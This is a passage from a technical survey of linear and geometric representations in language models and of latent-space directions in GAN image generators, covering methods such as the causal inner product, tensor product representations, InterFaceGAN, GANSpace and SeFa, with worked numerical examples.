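For example, they took o′ from Cat Stevens, added the resulting Δs to the activation for Miles Davis, and checked whether the model now predicted "guitar". They inverted only the largest components of W, because it is nearly impossible to invert exactly. Edits succeeded more often than the map's predictions, and the two success rates had a correlation of 0.84 across relations. But they had chosen the layer and the number of components for each relation to maximize the edits' success. When they chose them for the best predictions instead, the two rates agreed less closely.

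The maps can also recover facts that a model doesn't output. When a prompt states twice that the capital of England is Oslo, GPT-J almost always repeats the claim. On 11,891 prompts of this kind, the right answer was the model's top prediction 2% of the time and the maps' top prediction 54% of the time.

### Reading a concept and steering with it

Parallel offsets, linear probes and steering are different kinds of evidence for a direction. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models* (Park, Choe and Veitch, 2023) works out how the three are related at the very end of a language model.

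There, the model has a context vector λ(x) for the text so far and an output vector γ(y) for every possible next word, and

P(y | x) ∝ exp(λ(x) · γ(y))

This is the skip-gram formula with a whole text in place of the current word. Taking logarithms gives

log [P(queen | x) / P(king | x)] = λ(x) · (γ(queen) − γ(king))

If the offsets between the output vectors of all male–female word pairs lie along one direction g, then for a context vector λ, λ · g is proportional to the log-odds of the female word over the male word in every pair. The direction g can therefore be used as a linear probe on context vectors.

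For steering, g is usually the wrong vector to add. Take four words with these output vectors:

- king = (0, 0)
- queen = (1, 0)
- roi (French for king) = (1, 1)
- reine (French for queen) = (2, 1)

The gender offset is (1, 0) and the language offset is (1, 1). Adding (1, 0) to the context vector raises the log-odds of "queen" against "king" by 1, but it also raises those of "roi" against "king" by 1, because (1, 0) · (1, 1) = 1, so the text becomes more French as well as more female. Adding (1, −1) instead raises the log-odds of "queen" by the same amount and leaves those of "roi" unchanged.

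Park and colleagues call two concepts causally separable if they can vary freely, as gender and language can. A good steering vector for one concept has a positive dot product with that concept's offset and a dot product of zero with the offsets of all separable concepts. To find it, they changed the definition of the dot product so that separable concepts become perpendicular. They call the result a causal inner product:

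⟨u, v⟩ = uᵀ Cov(γ)⁻¹ v

Here Cov(γ) is the covariance matrix of the output vectors over the vocabulary. The formula assumes that, for a word drawn at random from the vocabulary, knowing one concept says nothing about a separable one. The steering vector is then

l = Cov(γ)⁻¹ g

In the example, the covariance matrix has the rows (0.5, 0.25) and (0.25, 0.25), and its inverse has the rows (4, −4) and (−4, 8). Multiplying the inverse by (1, 0) gives (4, −4), which points the same way as the vector (1, −1) found by hand.

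As with word vectors, an invertible change of coordinates can alter the cosines without altering the model's predictions, so there is no special reason to prefer the ordinary dot product. A theorem described in the survey *Beyond the Black Box* (2026) limits how much this matters. Under certain conditions, a linear property holds either in all models with the same output probabilities or in none of them. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) concludes that the hypothesis is a family of hypotheses that differ in which representations count as the same.

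### How strong the evidence for the causal inner product is

Park and colleagues tested 27 concepts on the output vectors of the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA-2. Of these, 22 came from BATS, four were language pairs, and one contrasted common and rare words. They projected each word pair's offset onto the average offset of the concept's other pairs. These projections were clearly larger than those of random word pairs for every concept except the relation between a thing and its part.

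Random pairs are an easy baseline to beat, however. Judging by Fournier and colleagues' shuffling test on static word vectors, mismatched country–capital pairs would probably beat it too.

Most pairs of concepts were nearly perpendicular under the causal inner product. *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* objects that this happens practically everywhere, including where it shouldn't. That is plausible, because even random directions are usually close to perpendicular in a space with thousands of dimensions. Related concepts, such as different verb forms, had larger inner products, and these exceptions are more informative.

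Park and colleagues tested steering by adding the male-to-female vector after the last layer. With the context "Long live the", this made "queen" the most likely next word and pushed "king" out of the top five. In tests with "king" and "King", it left capitalisation alone. At that point in the model, the change in log-odds is the dot product of the steering vector and the word offset, so the experiment confirms that the estimated vectors have the right dot products. It can't show that earlier layers compute with these directions, and Park and colleagues leave those layers to future work.

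Controlling each feature without affecting any other may also be impossible. A space with d dimensions has at most d mutually perpendicular directions, whichever inner product is used. *The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering* (2026) gives the example of three independent concepts in two dimensions, where changing one necessarily affects others. If language models store features in superposition, some side effects of steering are unavoidable.

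Many concepts, such as "is an animal", also have no natural opposite in the way that "female" does. *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models*, a follow-up by Park et al., represents such features as vectors with a definite length as well as a direction, and tests the theory in Gemma and LLaMA-3 on more than 900 concepts from WordNet, a database of word meanings. In this theory, categories such as mammal and bird form the corners of a polytope, and a hierarchy of concepts is related to perpendicular vectors. The objection in *Intricacies of Feature Geometry* also covers these shapes.

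*The Answer-Basin Representation Hypothesis* (2026) goes further, arguing that probes and steering vectors pick up statistics of the model's possible answers rather than concepts, and that they appear to track a concept when the researcher's labels happen to match those statistics.

### Storing order as a sum of products

A plain sum of feature vectors can't represent order. If the sequence 2, 1, 7 were stored as the sum of three number vectors, the sequence 7, 1, 2 would have the same vector. One could give "7 in third place" its own direction, but that direction would have no connection to the one for "7 in first place", and sentences would require an enormous number of directions.

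A tensor product representation (TPR), an older idea from cognitive science, avoids this by giving each item a vector f, called a filler, and each position a vector r, called a role. The tensor product f ⊗ r is the table of all products of a coordinate of f with a coordinate of r, and the representation is the sum over all items:

h = f₁ ⊗ r₁ + f₂ ⊗ r₂ + …

For example, let A = (1, 2) and B = (3, 1), with the role vectors (1, 0) for first place and (0, 1) for second place. "A B" is the table with rows (1, 3) and (2, 1), while "B A" has rows (3, 1) and (1, 2). Multiplying the table for "A B" by (0, 1) gives (3, 1), which is B. Role vectors don't have to line up with the axes, but they must be linearly independent (none is a weighted sum of the others) for items to be read out like this.

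Zhang and McCoy (2026), in *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations*, tested whether real networks store information this way. They fitted filler vectors, role vectors, a matrix W and a constant b so that

W vec(Σ fᵢ rᵢᵀ) + b

matched a network's activation, where "vec" writes the table out as one long vector.

This structure produces additive analogies. Write ⟨2 5 7⟩ for the activation after reading 2, 5, 7. In the difference ⟨2 5 7⟩ − ⟨2 1 7⟩, the constant and the terms for 2 and 7 cancel, leaving

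W vec((f₅ − f₁) r₂ᵀ)

where r₂ is the role of second place. The difference ⟨3 5 0⟩ − ⟨3 1 0⟩ is exactly the same, so

⟨2 1 7⟩ − ⟨3 1 0⟩ + ⟨3 5 0⟩ = ⟨2 5 7⟩

Zhang and McCoy trained three types of small recurrent network to copy or reverse sequences of six numbers drawn from a vocabulary of 20. When they tested analogies on the networks' activations, the right sequence ranked first 99.2% of the time. They kept the input sequences among the possible answers, so the exclusion rule that inflates word analogy scores didn't raise this one. The fitted TPRs explained 94% of the variance in the activations. When Zhang and McCoy gave a network's decoder the fitted vector instead of the real one, it produced the correct output 99.97% of the time.

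These networks only copied and reversed, so some regularity is expected. For natural language, Zhang and McCoy used sentences such as "the actor will see the chef", with 77 occupations and five verbs, and took subject, verb and object as roles. The fitted TPRs explained over 90% of the variance in three sentence embedding models, including ModernBERT. For three language models (Qwen3-8B, OLMo2-13B and GPT-OSS-20B), they explained over 60% of the variance in the activation at the final full stop. In ModernBERT, changing the subject of a sentence in the same way produced offsets with an average cosine of 0.89, far above the 0.295 that Fournier and colleagues found for inflections in word2vec. But the comparison favours ModernBERT, because these sentences differ in only one word.

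Zhang and McCoy also tested whether the language models use this structure. A model should continue "the actor will see the student. the student will be seen by the" with "actor". Copying in an activation from the same prompt with "linguist" in place of "actor" can change the answer to "linguist". When Zhang and McCoy instead used an activation built from the filler difference between "linguist" and "actor", the effects across layers and positions had a correlation above 0.999 with those of real copying in all three models.

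The analogies alone don't favour TPRs over a plain linear representation. If "5 in second place" and "1 in second place" each had an unrelated direction, the same terms would cancel and the analogy would still hold. A TPR differs in that 5 has the same filler vector in every position. In an exploratory test that bears on this difference, Zhang and McCoy left some combinations of filler and role out of the fitting, and the fitted TPRs still generalised to them. All these sentences followed one template, with roles the researchers had chosen in advance, so it remains open whether TPRs describe ordinary text as well.

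### Weekdays on a circle

The circles found by Engels and colleagues are the best-known counterexample to the idea that each feature is a line. To distinguish a single feature with two coordinates from two separate features, Engels and colleagues defined a feature as irreducible if no rotation and shift splits it into two statistically independent parts or into parts that are never active together. Latitude and longitude would be reducible in this sense, since a place can combine them more or less freely. On a circle, each coordinate determines the other up to its sign, so the two are not independent.

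They asked Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B questions such as "Two days from Monday is" and "Four months from January is". Mistral answered 31 of the 49 weekday questions and 125 of the 144 month questions correctly, and Llama answered 29 and 143. They then fitted a linear map from the activations at the weekday to the points

(cos(2πα/7), sin(2πα/7))

where α numbers the days of the week. To change the day, they moved the activation to the point for another day and set everything outside the plane of the circle to its average. In early layers, this had almost the same effect on the answer as replacing the whole activation with one from a prompt about the other day. So the plane holds nearly everything about the weekday that the model needs for the task.

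Finding a circle in a model doesn't show that the model uses it. GPT-2 had clear circles for days and months but answered only 8 of the weekday questions and 10 of the month questions correctly.

The circles refute the claim that all features are one-dimensional, but not the broader claim that Olah kept. Engels and colleagues still describe an activation as a sum of features, but use many small multi-dimensional features instead of one-dimensional ones. Among 1,000 groups of related directions in GPT-2, the circles for days, months and years ranked 9th, 28th and 15th on their measure of irreducibility. They found few other multi-dimensional features they could interpret, and couldn't tell whether few exist or their method missed them.

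The weekday circle is now disputed too. *Spokes, not a Ring* (2026) re-examines it in Llama-3.1-8B with 6,720 sentences such as "Usually on Monday, sometimes on Tuesday, her flight leaves", covering every pair of weekdays at five levels of relative confidence. If the model places uncertain days on a continuous ring, its representation of a sentence about Monday and Thursday should fall near Tuesday or Wednesday. If each weekday has its own direction and the two directions add, the representation should fall on a straight line between Monday and Thursday, inside the circle. This second result would bring weekdays closer to the original picture of separate directions. Engels and colleagues had found some support for a continuous ring in Mistral, where "very late on Monday" moved towards Tuesday, but the two accounts are hard to tell apart using neighbouring days.

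### Position stored as magnitude

Csordás and co-authors (2024) found a more serious exception when they trained recurrent networks to repeat a sequence. The smallest networks stored the item at each position with a different magnitude instead of in a different direction. The survey *Taxonomy, Opportunities, and Challenges of Representation Engineering for Large Language Models* (2025) calls these representations "onions" because one has to peel off the largest layer to reach the next.

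Suppose item a has the vector (1, 0) and item b has (0, 1), and the network multiplies the first item by 1 and the second by 0.1 before adding them:

| Sequence | Vector | Second item |
|---|---|---|
| b b | (0, 1.1) | b |
| b a | (0.1, 1) | a |
| a b | (1, 0.1) | b |
| a a | (1.1, 0) | a |

All four points lie on one straight line, and the second item alternates along it in the order b, a, b, a, so no linear probe can separate the a's from the b's. The second item is still easy to recover in two steps, because the larger coordinate gives the first item and subtracting that item leaves the second.

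Allowing features to have more dimensions accommodates a circle but not this encoding, because items at different positions share the same directions and "a in second place" has no subspace of its own. The representation is still a sum of vectors. It is even a TPR whose roles are the single numbers 1 and 0.1, but single numbers are never linearly independent, so the items can't be read out linearly. Zhang and McCoy found something similar in two of their three types of recurrent network, where linear probes failed to recover the items at some positions even though the fitted TPRs could replace the real activations without causing errors.

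Onion representations refute the strong claim that networks store everything as directions. They are weaker evidence about language models, because Csordás and co-authors found them in small recurrent networks trained on one artificial task, and the larger networks in the study did have linear representations.

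## Directions found with labels in image generators

Directions are easier to test in many image generators than in language models. The vector that determines the picture is the generator's input, so researchers can change it, run the generator again and look at the result. In a language model, they have to change activations while the model is running.

The classic generators of this kind are generative adversarial networks (GANs). *Generative Adversarial Networks* (2014) describes how two networks train against each other. The generator G turns a vector z of random numbers into an image G(z). The discriminator D looks at an image and outputs the probability that it is real. For a real image x and a generated one, training changes D to increase

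log D(x) + log(1 − D(G(z)))

and changes G so that D mistakes its images for real ones. The vectors z make up the latent space. This training uses no attribute labels, so any direction for smiling is a by-product of learning to draw convincing faces.

Most work on directions found with labels in GANs dates from 2015 to 2020. Schaerf (2025), in *The Evolving Nature of Latent Spaces*, describes a shift around 2020 to other designs, mainly diffusion models. She argues that a GAN's latent vector determines the entire image, while diffusion models spread that control over many layers.

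### Arithmetic with faces

For *Unsupervised Representation Learning with Deep Convolutional Generative Adversarial Networks* (2015), Radford, Metz and Chintala trained DCGAN, an early GAN, on about 350,000 faces from the web. They took the latent vectors of smiling women, subtracted those of women with a neutral expression and added those of men with a neutral expression. The generator drew a smiling man from the result. Similarly, man with glasses − man without glasses + woman without glasses gave a woman with glasses (*Generative Adversarial Networks and Adversarial Autoencoders*, 2021).

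Each term was an average over three generated faces. With only one face per term the results were "unstable". Radford and colleagues gave no reason, but it is probably because z also determines the hair, the face shape and the background, so the difference between two individual faces contains much more than a smile. The length of the vectors may matter too. If latent vectors are independent and centred on zero, adding and subtracting three of them gives a vector about √3, or 1.7, times as long as usual, which is longer than those the generator was trained on. Averaging three faces per term shortens each term by the same factor, so the result has about the usual length.

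For each sum, Radford and colleagues showed the resulting image and eight variants made by adding a little noise to the vector, but they reported no success rate. Doing the same arithmetic on pixels gave only a noisy overlap of faces, so the effect depends on the latent space. They also computed a "turn" vector from faces looking left and faces looking right. Adding it to other random faces changed their pose. *GANspection* (2019) repeated the smile arithmetic on a newer model, the progressive GAN, again with pictures as evidence.

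In one respect, this is a harder test than word analogies. The generator has to produce the answer as an image, whereas a word analogy is answered by searching a vocabulary with the question words excluded.

### Finding a direction with a classifier

Shen, Gu and colleagues (2019), in *Interpreting the Latent Space of GANs for Semantic Face Editing*, replaced hand-picked faces with automatic labels. Their method, InterFaceGAN, needs a trained generator and a classifier that recognises the attribute. They applied it to a progressive GAN trained on photographs of celebrities:

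1. Generate 500,000 faces from random vectors z, each with 512 numbers.
2. Score every face for smile, age, gender, glasses and pose with a classifier trained on labelled photographs.
3. For each attribute, keep the 10,000 faces with the highest scores and the 10,000 with the lowest.
4. Using 70% of these, fit a flat boundary that separates the latent vectors of the two groups.
5. Take the boundary's normal n, the vector of length 1 perpendicular to it, and edit a face by replacing z with z + αn.

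For example, a positive α makes the face older and a negative α makes it younger. The method assumes that the attribute score is proportional to n · z, so equal steps should change the score by equal amounts.

The table gives the percentage of faces that fell on the correct side of the boundary.

| Faces | Pose | Smile | Age | Gender | Glasses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6,000 held-out faces with extreme scores | 100.0 | 96.9 | 97.9 | 98.7 | 95.6 |
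| The other 480,000 faces | 90.3 | 78.5 | 75.3 | 84.2 | 80.1 |

The first row is an easy test because its faces come from the top and bottom 2% of scores. The second row includes ambiguous cases, such as middle-aged faces, for which the classifier's own labels are unreliable. The 80.1% for glasses is also hard to interpret, because glasses are rare in the training photographs and always answering "no" can therefore score well too.

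A linear classifier returns a boundary for any set of labels. With 512 coordinates, a flat boundary can separate almost any 512 vectors perfectly, even if the labels are random. Shen and colleagues used 14,000 training vectors per attribute, too many to separate this way if the labels were random, and they tested each boundary on faces outside the training set. The boundaries scored above the roughly 50% accuracy that random labels would have given, so they capture something about the images. Any label that depends on the image could produce such a boundary, however. When Shen and colleagues marked 4,000 badly drawn faces by hand, they also found a "quality" direction, and moving along it repaired some of the faults.

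The edits work only over a limited distance. For a random z, n · z follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, so fewer than one face in a million lies more than 5 units from the boundary. Edits within this range looked good, but further out the pictures no longer resembled the same person. Shen and colleagues point out that random sampling would almost never produce such vectors, but the failure still restricts the claim of linearity to the region where random faces lie.

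### Attributes that move together

A boundary can classify labeled images accurately and still reflect another attribute that is correlated with the label. *Sampling Generative Networks* (2016) computed a smile vector by subtracting the average latent vector of faces without a smile from that of faces with one. The first vectors also changed the person's gender, because the two groups contained different proportions of men and women. Duplicating some of the photographs until smiling was equally common among men and women removed the problem. *Image Counterfactual Sensitivity Analysis for Detecting Unintended Bias* (2019) balanced its data for smiling and gender in a similar way before fitting linear classifiers. Both approaches required researchers to know in advance which attributes to balance.

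Researchers call attributes entangled when moving along one direction changes several of them. Shen and colleagues measured the entanglement of two attributes both by the cosine between their directions and by the correlation between their scores in the 500,000 generated faces.

| Attributes | Cosine between directions | Correlation between scores |
|---|---|---|
| Age and gender | 0.49 | 0.42 |
| Age and glasses | 0.38 | 0.35 |
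| Gender and glasses | 0.52 | 0.47 |

For every pair that included pose or smile, both numbers were between −0.10 and 0.04. The two columns should be similar if the method's assumption holds, because the coordinates of z are independent and have equal variance. Two scores that are linear in z therefore have a correlation equal to the cosine between their directions.

*InterFaceGAN* (Shen, Yang and colleagues, 2020), a longer study of the method, found similar correlations in the real training photographs, where older people and men wear glasses more often. At least part of the entanglement therefore comes from the data.

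To change one attribute without the other, they removed the overlap between the directions. If n₁ is the direction to follow and n₂ the one to leave alone, the new direction is

n₁ − (n₁ · n₂) n₂

Suppose the latent space has two dimensions, with age direction n₁ = (0.6, 0.8) and gender direction n₂ = (1, 0). Their dot product is 0.6. Moving 5 units along n₁ adds (3, 4) to z, which raises the age value, n₁ · z, by 5 but also raises the gender value, n₂ · z, by 3. Subtracting the part of n₁ that lies along n₂ gives a new direction, (0.6, 0.8) − 0.6 × (1, 0) = (0, 0.8). Adding 5 times this direction, (0, 4), to z leaves gender unchanged and raises age by 0.8 × 4 = 3.2. Age rises less than before because the edit no longer includes the component shared with gender.

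Park and colleagues' steering vectors for language models serve the same purpose but require the causal inner product. The ordinary dot product is enough for z, because its coordinates are independent and have equal variance.

In Shen and colleagues' pictures, the projection prevents ageing from turning women into men, and it allows glasses to be added without changing age or gender. But it protects only attributes that have a classifier. In one edit that changed gender while holding age and glasses fixed, the hair blended into the background, and there was no background direction to prevent this.

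### Who scores the edits

Example pictures can be a biased selection, so Shen and colleagues also scored 2,000 faces before and after editing, and the target attribute's score rose as intended. However, they name no second attribute classifier, so the same network apparently supplied the labels and scored the edited faces. If that network classifies faces as old because they have grey hair, the method will find a direction that adds grey hair, and the age score will rise whether or not the face looks older.

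The changes in the other scores are more informative, because the method was not designed to produce them. In the progressive GAN, adding glasses raised the age score a lot, but making a face older barely affected the glasses score. The cosine between the two directions is the same in either order, so it can't show this difference.

A separate face recognition network provided a more independent check by measuring how much each edit changed the person's identity, on a scale from 0 to 1. In the progressive GAN, the change was 0.61 for gender, 0.55 for glasses, 0.53 for age, 0.48 for pose and 0.24 for smile. Some of this change is unavoidable, since glasses make anyone harder to recognise, but the scores suggest that most of these edits change more than the intended attribute.

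Human judgement avoids the circularity, which matters when researchers use edited faces to audit other software. *Towards causal benchmarking of bias in face analysis algorithms* (2020) had people label the random faces from which it learned its directions, and then annotate the edited faces. *Using latent space regression to analyze and leverage compositionality in GANs* (2021) used an attribute detector to even out how often generated men and women smile, but warns that a biased detector leaves its bias in the corrected images.

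### Zoom, shift and rotation

Jahanian, Chai and Isola (2019), in *On the "steerability" of generative adversarial networks*, found directions without any attribute classifier. Their supervision came from edited copies of the generator's own images. To find a zoom direction v, they enlarged the centre of a generated image by ordinary image processing and adjusted v to minimise the average of

|G(z + αv) − edit(G(z), α)|²

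over many values of z and α, where α sets the amount of zoom. They did the same for shifts, rotations and colour changes. When an edit left part of the frame empty, they ignored that part, and the generator had to fill it in.

The main experiments used BigGAN, a generator trained on 1,000 categories of photographs. Each edit had a single direction, which was used for all categories. Shifting a daisy downwards made sky appear above it, and shifting it upwards made grass appear below. Jahanian and colleagues measured shift and zoom with a separate object detector that located the main object in each image, so the measurement did not depend on the pixel comparison used to find the direction.

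The edits soon reached limits. They could not enlarge a Persian cat beyond a certain size or rotate a pizza. They could shift the object's most common position only between about 0.3 and 0.7 of the image's width or height. The limits also depended on the category. One direction turned red sports cars blue but left fire engines red, and another reddened a jellyfish but not a goldfinch.

Jahanian and colleagues suspected that the training photographs, in which fire engines are nearly always red, limited what the edits could change. For 100 categories, they compared how much a property varies in the photographs with how far the edit could move it. The correlations were 0.59 for brightness, 0.37 for zoom, 0.39 for vertical shifts and 0.28 for horizontal shifts. All were statistically significant, but a correlation of 0.37 accounts for only about 14% of the variation between categories. Following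 a straight path, with one fixed direction for every step, may partly explain the weak correlations. When a small neural network chose a new direction at each step, the correlation for zoom rose to 0.60, though the straight path kept the images more realistic.

An experiment on handwritten digits gives more direct evidence that the training data limits these edits. When Jahanian and colleagues added edited copies of the digits to the training data, the same kinds of edit came closer to their targets. Training the generator and the direction together improved the edits further. None of these methods produced realistic edits on CIFAR-10, a more varied set of small photographs.

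Another generator, StyleGAN, could produce green faces, which don't occur in its training data, so the data don't completely determine the limits. BigGAN was less able to change colour alone. For example, when Jahanian and colleagues brightened an image of an erupting volcano, the volcano became dormant.

### StyleGAN's second latent space

*A Style-Based Generator Architecture for Generative Adversarial Networks* (Karras, Laine and Aila, 2018) introduced StyleGAN. A network of eight layers first maps z to another vector, w, also with 512 numbers, and w then controls every layer of the part that draws the image. The space of w vectors is called W.

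Karras and colleagues argue that some entanglement in z is unavoidable. The vectors z follow a fixed distribution, usually a bell curve in every direction, and the generated faces have to match the frequencies in the training data. Suppose the data contain no men with long hair. If one coordinate of z controlled masculinity and another controlled hair length, random vectors would often produce long-haired men, and the discriminator would learn to reject those images. The generator therefore has to bend the map from z to faces to avoid this combination, and straight lines in z no longer change one attribute at a time. W has no prescribed distribution, so the mapping network can leave the region for long-haired men empty and let each attribute vary along a straight line. Training doesn't require this arrangement, but Karras and colleagues expect training to favour it because realistic images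 should be easier to generate from it.

They tested this with two measures. **Perceptual path length** is the average amount of visible change along a path between two random points. If glasses appear and vanish again on the way between two faces without glasses, the path is longer than necessary. To estimate it, they picked a random point p on such a path and a second point p′ slightly further along, at a distance of ε = 0.0001 in relative terms, and averaged

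d(G(p), G(p′)) / ε²

over 100,000 pairs. Here d is an image distance fitted to human judgements of similarity. It grows with the square of a small change, which is why they divide by ε².

**Linear separability** resembles the first steps of InterFaceGAN. Classifiers label 200,000 generated images for 40 attributes, and the less confident half drops out. For each attribute, a linear boundary then predicts the label Y from the latent vector. If X is the boundary's prediction, the conditional entropy H(Y|X) measures how uncertain the label remains once X is known. The score is

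exp(Σᵢ H(Yᵢ|Xᵢ))

and perfect boundaries would give 1. Lower values are better for both measures.

| Generator | Space | Path length | Separability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traditional | z | 412.0 | 10.78 |
| Traditional with mapping network | z | 896.2 | 170.29 |
| Traditional with mapping network | W | 324.5 | 6.52 |
| StyleGAN without noise inputs | W | 446.2 | 3.61 |
| StyleGAN with noise inputs | W | 200.5 | 3.54 |
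| Final StyleGAN | W | 234.0 | 3.79 |

The first three rows test the argument most cleanly because they isolate the mapping network. With the network added, W scored better on both measures than z had without it, while z itself became far more entangled. StyleGAN's short paths also depend on its noise inputs, which supply random detail such as the placement of individual hairs. Without them, its paths in W were longer than those of the traditional generator in z.

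The exponential exaggerates the difference between the separability scores. A score of 10.78 corresponds to an average remaining uncertainty of 0.059 per attribute, and 3.79 to 0.033, whereas a coin toss has 0.69. A rare attribute also has low uncertainty even if the boundary is useless, so the scores are better for comparing generators than for judging one alone. Classifiers supplied the labels here too.

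InterFaceGAN also compared edits in W with edits in StyleGAN's z. Shen and colleagues reported that long edits worked better in W. Age edits changed identity by 0.28 in W and 0.47 in z, and gender edits changed it by 0.40 in W and 0.51 in z, but pose edits changed it slightly more in W. Because w enters the generator at every layer, the researchers could also apply an edit to only some layers. Nearly all of the effect on gender came from the third and fourth of the 18 layers, and most of the effect on pose came from the first two.

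The directions for different attributes were almost perpendicular in W, but making a face older could still add glasses. Projection can't prevent this, because the directions have almost no overlap to subtract. Shen and colleagues concluded that StyleGAN had learned an age direction that includes glasses even though it is perpendicular to the glasses direction. If the score for glasses depended only on position along its own direction, a perpendicular move would leave it unchanged. A cosine near zero in W therefore doesn't guarantee that two attributes can change independently.

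## Directions found without labels in image generators

InterFaceGAN can find a direction only for an attribute that somebody has thought of and trained a classifier to recognise. Other methods need no labels. They take a trained generator and return a list of directions, sometimes hundreds. A person then has to generate pictures along each direction and decide what it changes, if anything.

### Principal components of latent vectors

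Random latent vectors z give no hint about which directions matter, because they vary equally in every direction. Härkönen, Hertzmann and colleagues (2020), in *GANSpace*, therefore looked one step further into the generator. For StyleGAN, their method works as follows:

1. Draw a million random vectors z and compute w = M(z) for each, where M is the mapping network.
2. Find the principal components v₁, v₂, … of the w vectors, starting with the largest.
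3. Edit an image by replacing w with w + x₁v₁ + x₂v₂ + …, where each x is a slider that starts at zero.

BigGAN has no w, so they computed the components from the outputs of an early layer and then carried each one back to z. If xⱼ is the position of sample j along a component, the matching latent direction is the u that minimises

Σⱼ |u xⱼ − zⱼ|²

In StyleGAN2, the largest component for faces mostly changed gender, and the second changed both gender and head rotation. Applying the second component to only the first three of the 18 layers rotated the head with less change in gender.

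As a check, they generated cats while holding the eight largest components fixed and randomising the other 504. The pose and camera angle stayed roughly the same while the cat and the background changed. Randomising only the eight largest did the reverse. When they randomised eight random directions instead, almost nothing changed. That contrast is partly built into the method, since eight random directions out of 512 hold only 1.6% of the variance on average. The separation of pose from appearance isn't built in, so it is more interesting, although the evidence for it consists of pictures.

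Many components were entangled. Making a car sportier also put it on an open road, and rotating a dog often opened its mouth. The effect of some edits depended on the starting image. A "wrinkles" edit aged adult faces but had no significant effect on a child's face.

### Eigenvectors of a weight matrix

Shen and Zhou (2020), in *Closed-Form Factorization of Latent Semantics in GANs*, did without samples. Their method, SeFa, uses the fact that a generator's first step is usually an affine map,

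y = Az + b

Moving z by αn therefore changes y by αAn, whatever the value of z. If An is zero, the image doesn't change at all. Shen and Zhou look for the directions n of length 1 that change y most, which means maximising

|An|² = nᵀAᵀAn

Adding a Lagrange multiplier λ for the condition nᵀn = 1 and setting the derivative to zero gives

AᵀAn = λn

The candidates are thus the eigenvectors of AᵀA, and |An|² equals the eigenvalue λ, so the method returns the eigenvectors with the largest eigenvalues.

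For example, if A has the rows (2, 1) and (1, 2), then AᵀA has the rows (5, 4) and (4, 5). Its eigenvectors are (0.71, 0.71), with λ = 9, and (0.71, −0.71), with λ = 1. A step of length 1 moves y by 3 along the first eigenvector and by 1 along the second.

In StyleGAN, A is the matrix that turns w into a layer's settings, and the matrices of several layers can be stacked. The calculation takes less than a second.

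*OptGAN* (2022) describes SeFa as approximately a principal component analysis of the weights, and GANSpace as a principal component analysis of the latent vectors. If z has equal variance in every direction, the covariance matrix of y is AAᵀ, and GANSpace's regression maps the principal components of y back to the eigenvectors of AᵀA, which are the directions SeFa finds. The two methods give different results for StyleGAN because w varies more in some directions than in others.

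SeFa selects for large changes, so it can miss attributes that alter only a small part of the picture. In a progressive GAN trained on celebrity photos, it found no direction for glasses. The best substitute raised the glasses score by 0.09, but the gender score by 0.55 and the age score by 0.46. InterFaceGAN, which uses labels, did only somewhat better. Its glasses direction raised the glasses score by 0.24 and the gender score by 0.37. However, SeFa did find directions for hair styles and brightness, for which classifiers are hard to obtain.

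### Directions that a second network can tell apart

Voynov and Babenko (2020), in *Unsupervised Discovery of Interpretable Directions in the GAN Latent Space*, learned K directions a₁, …, a_K together with a second network, the reconstructor. The generator G stays fixed. Each training step has four parts:

1. Draw a latent vector z, a direction number k and a step size ε between −6 and 6.
2. Generate the two images G(z) and G(z + εaₖ).
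3. Let the reconstructor guess k and ε from the two images.
4. Adjust the reconstructor and the directions to reduce the loss L = L_class(k, k̂) + 0.25 |ε − ε̂|, where k̂ and ε̂ are the guesses and L_class penalises wrong direction numbers.

Training favours directions whose effects are easy to distinguish, in the hope that each will change only one thing. The loss doesn't measure whether a direction is meaningful, so Voynov and Babenko had to block two shortcuts. They fixed the length of each direction at 1, because a very long step makes nearly all images look alike and the direction becomes easy to recognise. They also included the ε term, because without it some directions turned every image into the same picture.

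They also had eleven people with a background in machine learning judge the directions. A direction counted as interpretable if it had a consistent effect on ten random images and changed a single, easily interpreted factor. The table gives the average percentage of directions that passed.

| Generator trained on | Learned directions | Coordinate axes | Random directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 47 | 0 | 6 |
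| Anime faces | 26 | 0 | 0 |
| Celebrity faces | 30 | 22 | 29 |
| Photographs of 1,000 categories (BigGAN) | 69 | 66 | 19 |

Trained directions were barely better than random ones for celebrity faces, or than the coordinate axes for BigGAN. They were more varied, however. In BigGAN, most of the interpretable random directions zoomed the image, and most of the interpretable axes changed its colour or texture.

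One BigGAN direction turned the background white without changing the main object. To test it without relying on human judgments of the pictures, Voynov and Babenko marked the white pixels as background, trained a segmentation network on the resulting masks and ran it on real photographs. The average error per pixel was 0.099, which was competitive with other methods that used the same amount of labelling.

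### Single channels in StyleGAN2

In *StyleSpace Analysis*, Wu, Lischinski and Shechtman (2020) asked whether some attributes each have their own axis. Image generators group the units of a layer into channels. A channel applies the same weights at every position in the image, so its output is a map of activations. In StyleGAN2, each layer converts w into one style parameter per channel, which controls that channel's strength. Together these parameters form the space S, which has 9,088 dimensions in a generator of 1,024-pixel images. An elementwise nonlinearity follows, so the basis of S is privileged.

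Wu and colleagues generated 500,000 faces, labelled them with classifiers for 31 attributes, and trained models to predict the attributes from each space's coordinates. Disentanglement is 1 if every coordinate helps predict at most one attribute. Completeness is 1 if every attribute depends on at most one coordinate. Informativeness measures how accurate the predictions are.

| Space | Disentanglement | Completeness | Informativeness |
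|---|---|---|---|
| z | 0.31 | 0.21 | 0.72 |
| W | 0.54 | 0.57 | 0.97 |
| S | 0.75 | 0.87 | 0.99 |

These scores are based on individual coordinates, so they would be low even for perfectly separate directions that lie at an angle to the axes. The low score of z is therefore weak evidence against separate directions there, and the middling score of W is compatible with the clean directions that InterFaceGAN found in it. The high score of S is more informative, because it suggests that many attributes line up with single channels. The size of S doesn't explain its high score. In a separate comparison, S scored 0.63 for disentanglement, while a version of W with a different w for each layer scored 0.54, even though it has 9,216 dimensions.

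Next, they measured which part of the image each channel affects. In the face generator, 1,871 (31%) of the 6,048 channels that control image content consistently affected one region, such as the hair or the mouth. The share was 15% in the car generator and 8% in the bedroom generator.

To find a channel that controls an attribute, Wu and colleagues looked for the style channels whose values differed most between example images and the average image, then inspected the top 30 by eye. Of 26 attributes, 16 had at least one channel that controlled the attribute on its own. Gender, black hair and grey hair had exactly one each, while attributes such as "young" and "chubby" had none. When they changed gender, grey hair or lipstick by the same amount with each method, editing a single channel changed the scores of other attributes less than GANSpace or InterFaceGAN did.

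### Switching units off and on

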